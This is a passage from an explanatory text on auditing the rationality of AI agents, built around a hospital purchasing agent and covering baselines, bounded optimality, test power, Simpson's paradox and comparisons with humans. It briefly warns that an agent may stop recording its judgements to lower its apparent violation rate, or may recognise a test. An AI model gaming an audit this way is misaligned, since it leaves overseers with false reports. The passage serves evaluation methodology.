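Bonás and colleagues guard against that last possibility by pairing some harmful requests with legitimate ones that need the same tools. Across all the models, agents completed 82.8% of the legitimate tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all of them and acted on none of the matching harmful requests, so a model can refuse harmful requests and still be useful. The equivalent for the purchasing agent is to publish how many orders it completed correctly.

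The other tricks are harder to use if the hospital writes the goal and chooses the tasks, and if the auditor reports undecided cases instead of dropping them. In the example, the vaguer goal could give from 4 to 12 violations out of 200, or a rate of 2% to 6%. A wide range would show that the goal is too vague to support a precise rate. The auditor should also watch for a sudden fall in the number of opportunities per run, since that number will fall if the agent has only stopped recording its judgements.

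### What a published rate must report

- The standard, in full, with who wrote it and when. If the standard is a goal, this includes whether it is the operative goal or the mandate.
- The unit, the definition of an opportunity, and the rule for a violation.
- The numbers of actions, opportunities, violations and undecided cases, so that readers can calculate other rates.
- The source of the tasks and how the auditor chose them, since a different mix can change the rate.
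- The exact version of the agent, with its system prompt, tools, temperature and any other settings.
- The number of separate tasks, the number of runs of each, and the number of opportunities per run.
- The judge's identity and what it could see, its sensitivity and specificity, and the number of human verdicts behind those figures.
- The flagged rate and the corrected rate, with an interval that allows for both clustering and the judge's errors. If there were no violations, the highest rate that the data still allow.
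- The mean regret where somebody can price the losses, and the worst single violation in any case.
- How often the agent completed its tasks correctly.
- Any evidence that the agent recognised the test, and the rate on live decisions if the auditor has one.

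## What to compare an agent with

Suppose an auditor reports that a hospital's purchasing agent acts against its own judgement at 4.5% of opportunities. Whether that rate is high depends on the baseline, which is the policy, agent or population that the auditor compares the agent with. The hospital needs the purchasing clerk's rate if it is deciding whether to replace the clerk with the agent, and the current version's rate if it is deciding whether to install an update. The rate of an agent that orders at random shows whether the test was hard enough to be informative, and an ideal agent's results show how much the agent could still improve.

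### Random policies and ideal maximisers

Stuart Armstrong argues that nobody can say whether humans are mainly rational without specifying what to compare them with. Let $V$ measure how well a person's life goes by human preferences, including wealth, health, friendship and happiness, scaled so that a random agent gets 0 and an unlimited maximiser of $V$ expects to get 1. The maximiser could work out cures for several diseases from a few research articles, or write a superintelligent program to pursue $V$. Armstrong guesses that a human would get $10^{-100}$ or less, which is almost indistinguishable from random.

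He then measures the same people by how unlikely their behaviour would be if they acted at random. Suppose walking to a door takes 20 actions, each a choice between two options. A random agent would get all 20 right about once in a million attempts (one in $2^{20}$), so the walk represents 20 bits of successful choice. A day of walking, eating and talking adds up to thousands of bits, so by this measure people are extraordinarily good at getting what they want.

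The figure of $10^{-100}$ is only a guess, but the same reversal appears in a small example. Suppose a catalogue lists 1,024 offers. One is worth 10,000 dollars to the hospital, two are worth 100, and the rest are worth nothing. The purchasing agent picks one of the 100-dollar offers. Only three offers are at least that good, so the choice represents

$$\log_2\frac{1024}{3} \approx 8.4 \text{ bits}$$

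out of the 10 bits needed to single out the best offer, or 84%. But a random pick is worth about 10 dollars on average, so by value the agent has covered only

$$\frac{100-10}{10{,}000-10} \approx 0.9\%$$

of the distance from random to ideal. Both calculations use the same two baselines, so an auditor has to specify the measure as well as the comparison. The hospital should use the second one, because it cares about dollars and not about how improbable the order was.

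### How rare rational agents are

David Manheim, who came up with the candy-bar shopper, asks what share of all possible agents is rational. Suppose an agent compares $k$ items in pairs and always prefers one of the two. There are $2^{k(k-1)/2}$ possible patterns of preference, but only $k!$ of them fit a ranking, so the share without a circle is

$$\frac{k!}{2^{k(k-1)/2}}.$$

An agent that flips a coin for each pair has a 75% chance of passing a test of transitivity with three items, 37.5% with four, 2.2% with six and about one in ten million with ten. An auditor who finds no circular preferences among three suppliers therefore has only weak evidence that the purchasing agent is consistent, but luck is not a plausible explanation for finding none among ten.

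Manheim's other illustration is chess. He cites the mathematician Claude Shannon's estimate that a player has about 30 reasonable moves at each turn of a 40-move game. If only one of them is best each time, an agent that chose among them at random would play a perfect game with a probability of about $30^{-40}$, or $10^{-59}$. Manheim also lets his agents attempt illegal moves, which lose the game at once, so perfect players are even rarer.

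Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, objected that perfect play is too strict a standard. A player rated 2500 serves the goal of winning better than one rated 1800, who serves it better than one rated 1000, so many imperfect players are still somewhat rational. Manheim expects almost all possible chess programs to fail even this looser standard. He points to a program that plays random legal moves. It is rated 255 among amateur chess programs and only occasionally beats some of the worst.

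Manheim himself raises a more serious objection, that the share depends on which agents one counts as possible. Nearly all agents are irrational if every pattern of preferences counts, but all are rational by definition if only rankings count. Allowing illegal chess moves has a similar effect. Developers also train agents rather than picking them at random from the possible ones, and even a language model trained on records of chess games plays far better than a random program. One can therefore infer very little from Manheim's claim about how likely a particular purchasing agent is to be irrational.

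An ordinary random baseline also depends on which actions it can choose from. A program that clicks at random anywhere on the screen would almost never place a valid order, so any working agent would look very good by comparison. A program that picks at random from the suppliers on the order form is a much more useful baseline.

### The best program for the same computer

In the comments on Armstrong's argument, one reader objected that a being can be irrational only within its limits, since nobody calls a person irrational for failing to fly away from a lion. The reply was that "within the limits of their intelligence" could excuse any mistake. Both points seem right, which suggests that a fair standard has to state the limits precisely.

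The economist Herbert Simon began work on bounded rationality in the 1950s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he introduced the term when he argued that economists should replace perfect rationality with a kind that real organisms could achieve, given their information and computing power. His best-known proposal is satisficing, in which an agent decides in advance what would be good enough (its "aspiration level") and stops searching when it finds an option that meets that level.

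Satisficing can save a lot of effort. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) simulated a randomised version with a million options, whose values were the squares of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. More searching brought smaller and smaller gains. A simple satisficer that inspects these options in random order and accepts anything worth at least 0.81 would need about ten inspections on average, because a tenth of the options are that good. Raising the aspiration level to 0.98 would take about 100. To be certain of finding the best option, a maximiser would have to inspect all million.

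As a baseline, satisficing depends heavily on who sets the aspiration level. If the hospital accepts any price up to 600 dollars, Alder at 400 and Birch at 520 are both good enough. If it accepts only 500, Birch fails. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a paper from 1995, note that Simon's work helped to describe real decision makers but did not produce a general account of how a limited agent should be designed. They distinguish four notions of rationality:

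| Notion | What the agent does | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Takes the action with the highest expected utility at every instant, given its information | Thinking takes time, so no real agent can do this outside trivial environments |
| Calculative rationality | Eventually returns what would have been the best choice when it started thinking | A chess program may find the right move but take $10^{50}$ times too long |
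| Metalevel rationality | Chooses the best combination of thinking and acting for each decision | Deciding how to think also takes time, and is often harder than the original decision |
| Bounded optimality | Runs a program that does as well as any other program its machine could run | Finding that program may be extremely hard |

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi give a slightly different list, with Simon's bounded rationality in place of metalevel rationality.

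The difference between the first notion and the last is what one is allowed to choose. Let $V$ now stand for an agent's expected performance across a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$. A perfectly rational agent has the best possible rule $f$ for turning observations into actions:

$$f_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{f} V(f,\mathbf{E}).$$

A bounded-optimal agent has the best program $l$ among those that its machine $M$ can run, a set written $\mathcal{L}_M$:

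$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l\,\in\,\mathcal{L}_M} V(l,M,\mathbf{E}).$$

In tournament chess, a program that searched every line of play to the end would choose perfect moves but run out of time. Perfect play requires choosing those moves within the time limit, which no program on an ordinary computer can do.

Suppose the purchasing agent can choose a supplier in three ways, and each minute of delay costs the hospital one dollar.

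| Procedure | Value of the order | Minutes needed | Value after the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder from last week's supplier | 380 | 0 | 380 |
| Compare the price lists | 420 | 1 | 419 |
| Check every supplier's references | 440 | 60 | 380 |

An agent that compares the price lists does 21 dollars worse than an ideal maximiser that thinks instantly, but as well as the best procedure available to it. Russell and Subramanian prove that, in simple tasks like this one, the best program runs whichever single procedure has the highest value after subtracting the loss from delay. If delay does no harm until a fixed deadline, the best program runs the most valuable procedure that can finish in time. With a deadline in two hours, the agent should check the references, so stopping at the price lists would be a 20-dollar mistake even compared with the best available procedure.

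Bounded optimality applies to programs, not to single actions. An agent that chooses suppliers by comparing price lists will sometimes pick one whose references would have revealed a problem. The order is a bad one, but it does not show that the agent should have had a different program. The standard is therefore more useful to an auditor judging the agent's design than to one judging a single order.

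The main weakness of comparing an agent with the best program its machine could run is that this program is usually unknown. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, and Russell and Subramanian could not say which is best at chess. They did find best programs for a simple model of a mail-sorting machine. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell suggests starting with very restricted machines and environments.

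A purchasing agent built on a language model is far from restricted, so the auditor can only test it against other programs with the same budget. If one of them does better across the same range of orders, the agent was not bounded-optimal, but if none does, a better program may still exist. The auditor also has to define "the same budget", since two agents that spend the same amount of money may take very different amounts of time.

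### Tests that a random chooser can pass

Suppose the hospital tells its agent to buy at the lowest cost by a fixed day from approved suppliers, while a clinic tells a different agent to get "good value". The clinic's goal is so vague that almost any order satisfies it. A program that picked at random would pass 95% of the time at the clinic and only 30% at the hospital. The clinic's agent passes on 97% of its orders and the hospital's on 90%. If we ignore the difference in goals and compare only violation rates, 3% against 10%, the clinic's agent appears less than a third as irrational.

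Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, discuss the same problem in economics. When shoppers' purchases pass a test of consistency, the theory may be right or the test may be so undemanding that nearly anything passes. Beatty and Crawford distinguish the two with a measure from the economist Reinhard Selten, which subtracts the pass rate expected by chance ($a$) from the actual pass rate ($r$):

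$$\text{predictive success} = r - a.$$

The clinic's agent scores $0.97 - 0.95 = 0.02$, and the hospital's scores $0.90 - 0.30 = 0.60$.

Stephen Bronars proposed calculating a test's power, the probability that random choices will fail it, before looking at anybody's results. For a budget test, a computer repeatedly spends the whole budget at random and counts how often the resulting purchases violate GARP. The clinic's test has a power of 5%, while the hospital's has 70%. Selten's measure can use the same simulation, because his chance pass rate is one minus this power, but it describes a set of results rather than the test itself.

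The hospital's agent may not be better than the clinic's, although it scored 0.60 and the clinic's scored 0.02. Even a perfect agent could score only 0.05 at the clinic, so the test there barely shows how good an agent is. To compare the two agents, an auditor should run both under the strict mandate.

Demuynck (2015), in *Statistical inference for measures of predictive success*, describes two alternatives to subtraction, and gives confidence intervals for all three measures.

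| Measure | Clinic's agent | Hospital's agent |
|---|---|---|
| $r - a$ | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| $r/a$ | 1.02 | 3.00 |
| $(r-a)/(1-a)$ | 0.40 | 0.86 |

The last measure is the share of chance failures that the agent avoids. It is more favorable to the clinic's agent, which scores 0.40 because it fails 3% of the time and a random chooser would fail 5%. But dividing by that small 5% magnifies the uncertainty. If the 97% comes from 200 independent orders, the 95% interval for the 0.40 runs from about −0.07 to 0.87.

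Demuynck applied the measures to the purchases of 671 Spanish households over two years. For GARP, $r-a$ was 0.012, with an interval from −0.008 to 0.033, so the households did not do clearly better than chance. His figures imply that around 90% of random purchases would have passed. Another test allowed for habits that build up and wear off, with tobacco as the habit-forming product. Only about half of the households passed it, but $r-a$ was 0.15 because random purchases passed much less often than they did for GARP. A test with a lower pass rate can therefore give better evidence that a theory fits.

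The ratio $r/a$ can mislead when hardly anyone passes. Demuynck's highest ratio, 6.7, was for a third test, which checks whether households plan their spending over time in a standard way. This seems to reflect a single household that passed a test random purchases almost never pass, and the interval runs from −6.5 to 19.8.

How often random choices pass a test also depends on how many errors the auditor allows. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), a study of whether people consider their decisions separately or together, reports that, with no errors allowed, random choices would pass its loosest test 43% of the time and its strictest about once in ten million attempts. On another test, allowing two errors raised the rate from 9% to 41%. An auditor who ignores an agent's small violations, such as losses of less than five dollars, should therefore also ignore them when calculating how often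 random choices pass.

An average rate of contradiction can hide the fact that some choices could not have revealed one. Suppose an order form offers Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, and a later one offers only Birch and Dogwood. A random chooser has a one-in-three chance of contradicting itself by taking Birch once and Dogwood once. But if the agent picks Cedar on the first form, neither option on the second can contradict that choice, so the auditor should not count the second form as an opportunity for contradiction.

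### Other agents and other tasks

An auditor should compare two agents only when they have the same information. In *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government*, Doyle (1987) counts one agent as more rational than another only if it takes account of more of its preferences when both are in the same state of knowledge. He adds that there may be no overall ranking, since one agent may handle its beliefs better while the other handles its desires better.

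Doyle also warns that a more rational agent need not get better results. A chess program that looks three moves ahead may happen to pick the best move, then abandon it for a worse one when it looks four moves ahead. An auditor who compares only a few results could easily prefer the weaker program, so the comparison needs to cover many decisions.

Those decisions must also be similarly difficult. Suppose a hospital runs two purchasing agents, A and B, and sends most of its difficult orders to A.

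| | Easy opportunities | Hard opportunities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 violation in 100 (1%) | 180 in 900 (20%) | 181 in 1,000 (18.1%) |
| Agent B | 18 violations in 900 (2%) | 25 in 100 (25%) | 43 in 1,000 (4.3%) |

A has the lower rate on both kinds of order, but its overall rate is more than four times as high, an example of Simpson's paradox. The overall rates differ mostly because the hospital gave A more of the hard orders. If the hospital relied on overall rates, it would replace the better agent.

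The remedy is to calculate what each agent's rate would be on the same mix of orders. If $r_k$ is an agent's rate on orders of kind $k$, and $w_k$ is the share of that kind in the chosen mix, the standardised rate is

$$r_{\text{std}} = \sum_k w_k r_k.$$

With equal numbers of easy and hard orders, A violates the standard on 10.5% of orders and B on 13.5%. If the hospital expects 80% of its future orders to be easy, the rates are 4.8% and 6.6%. A has the lower rate under any mix because it does better on both kinds of order. If B violated the standard on only 15% of hard orders, A would be the better choice only if more than 83% of orders were easy. Because the mix can change which agent does better, the auditor should choose it before seeing the results, ideally from the hospital's own forecast.

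Standardising makes the comparison fairer but less precise. B's rate on hard orders comes from only 100 opportunities, yet the equal mix gives it half the total weight. The 3-point difference between A and B has a margin of error of about 4.6 points either way, even if every opportunity is independent, so these records don't establish which agent is better. Sending more hard orders to B would make the comparison more precise.

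No choice of weights makes two agents comparable if they have no tasks in common. Suppose A only buys masks and B only writes code. The formula requires each agent's rate on each kind of task, but nobody has observed A's rate on code or B's on masks. Labelling some of each agent's work "hard" doesn't solve this, because a hard purchase and a hard programming problem needn't be equally hard. The auditor can instead compare A with a purchasing clerk and B with a programmer. If A makes half as many mistakes as the clerk and B makes twice as many as the programmer, the hospital has more reason to worry about B. But this doesn't show that A makes fewer mistakes than B, since clerks may make far more mistakes than programmers.

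### The same agent before an update

Tasks are much easier to match when the baseline is an earlier version of the same agent, because the auditor can give both versions identical orders. Suppose the old version violates the standard on 20 of 200 orders and the new one on 10. If each version had received its own random sample, the 95% interval for the difference of 10 would be about 0 to 20, so the update might have had no effect. If both received the same 200 orders, the auditor can see which results changed. If the new version fixed 12 of the old violations and introduced two, the interval is about 3 to 17, which is fairly good evidence of an improvement.

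The auditor should change only one thing at a time. If the hospital rewrites the system prompt on the day it installs a new model, the auditor can't tell which change made the difference. The hospital also has to keep the old version available, because its record from last year reflects last year's prices and shortages. The new version may be better than the old one and still be poor, so the hospital will usually want at least one other baseline.

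### People on the same test

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* compared four models with human subjects on budget tests. The human results came from the baseline condition of an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues, which also tested GPT-3.5. On Afriat's index, the GPT and DeepSeek models were more consistent than people in choices about both risk and sharing money. Qwen was more consistent than people about sharing, and Llama was less consistent than people about risk. All these differences were significant at the 1% level.

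Statistical significance doesn't show that a difference is large. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), which reports the earlier experiment, gives averages for how far GPT-3.5 and the human subjects exceeded random choosers on Afriat's index:

| Domain | GPT-3.5 | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.279 | 0.262 | 0.017 |
| Time | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.008 |
| Sharing money | 0.275 | 0.247 | 0.028 |
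| Food | 0.281 | 0.244 | 0.037 |

GPT-3.5's average index was above 0.997, so random choosers must have scored about 0.72 and people about 0.98 in the domain of risk. The model and the people both scored close to the maximum, which left little room for a difference to appear. A harder test might separate them more clearly. Andrews points out that large amounts of data are much easier to collect from language models than from human subjects, so the difficulty would be finding people willing to take such a test.

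The 2025 study also used a kind of Turing test, in which one consistency score drawn from a model was compared with one drawn from a person to judge which was more likely to have come from a human. All four models were judged at least as likely to be human in more than half of the comparisons, while 100 simulated random agents, each making 25 choices, failed. Passing this test shows that a model's scores resemble human scores, but not that the model reasons as people do. A model could also fail by being more consistent than almost anyone.

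A difference in scores may also come from the way the test was given. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi recommend "species-fair" comparisons, which take account of the constraints on both humans and machines. Otherwise, poor performance caused by those constraints may be mistaken for a lack of competence. A clerk working from memory may buy from the wrong supplier, even though she could easily choose correctly with the approved list in front of her. A language model may fail because the price list is a blurry image, even though it could easily handle the same prices as text.

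The agent and the people it is compared with should also receive the same instructions. Tak and colleagues told models to maximise monetary gain in some of their tests of the axioms. People who weren't told this might sensibly care about other things, and their choices would then look less consistent with a goal they were never given. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* raises the more basic problem that the classical theory concerns one agent choosing from explicit budgets, whereas tests of language models treat the prompt as something like a budget and the generated text as the purchase. The same score may therefore not mean quite the same thing for a language model as for the agent in the classical theory.

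A hundred runs of one model show how much a single system varies, but they are also easily confused with a hundred people, who differ in their preferences and abilities. If the auditor lets the model try each order 20 times and keeps the best attempt, the auditor should do the same for the clerk, or do it for neither.

Time is the hardest condition to match. Suppose the clerk violates the mandate on 9% of orders when she has two minutes for each and on 3% when she has ten, while the agent violates it on 6% and takes 20 seconds. The agent does better than the clerk with two minutes but worse than the clerk with ten. Giving the clerk only 20 seconds would make the times equal, but it would mostly test how fast she reads. Edge, a website that publishes essays by scientists, makes a similar point about judging people by an ideal that ignores time: a decision to pull a pedestrian out of the path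 of a car is of little use if it takes more than a few seconds. For masks that are due on Friday, the hospital has ten minutes to spend on an order, so it should compare the agent with the clerk who has ten minutes and let the agent use the extra time as well.
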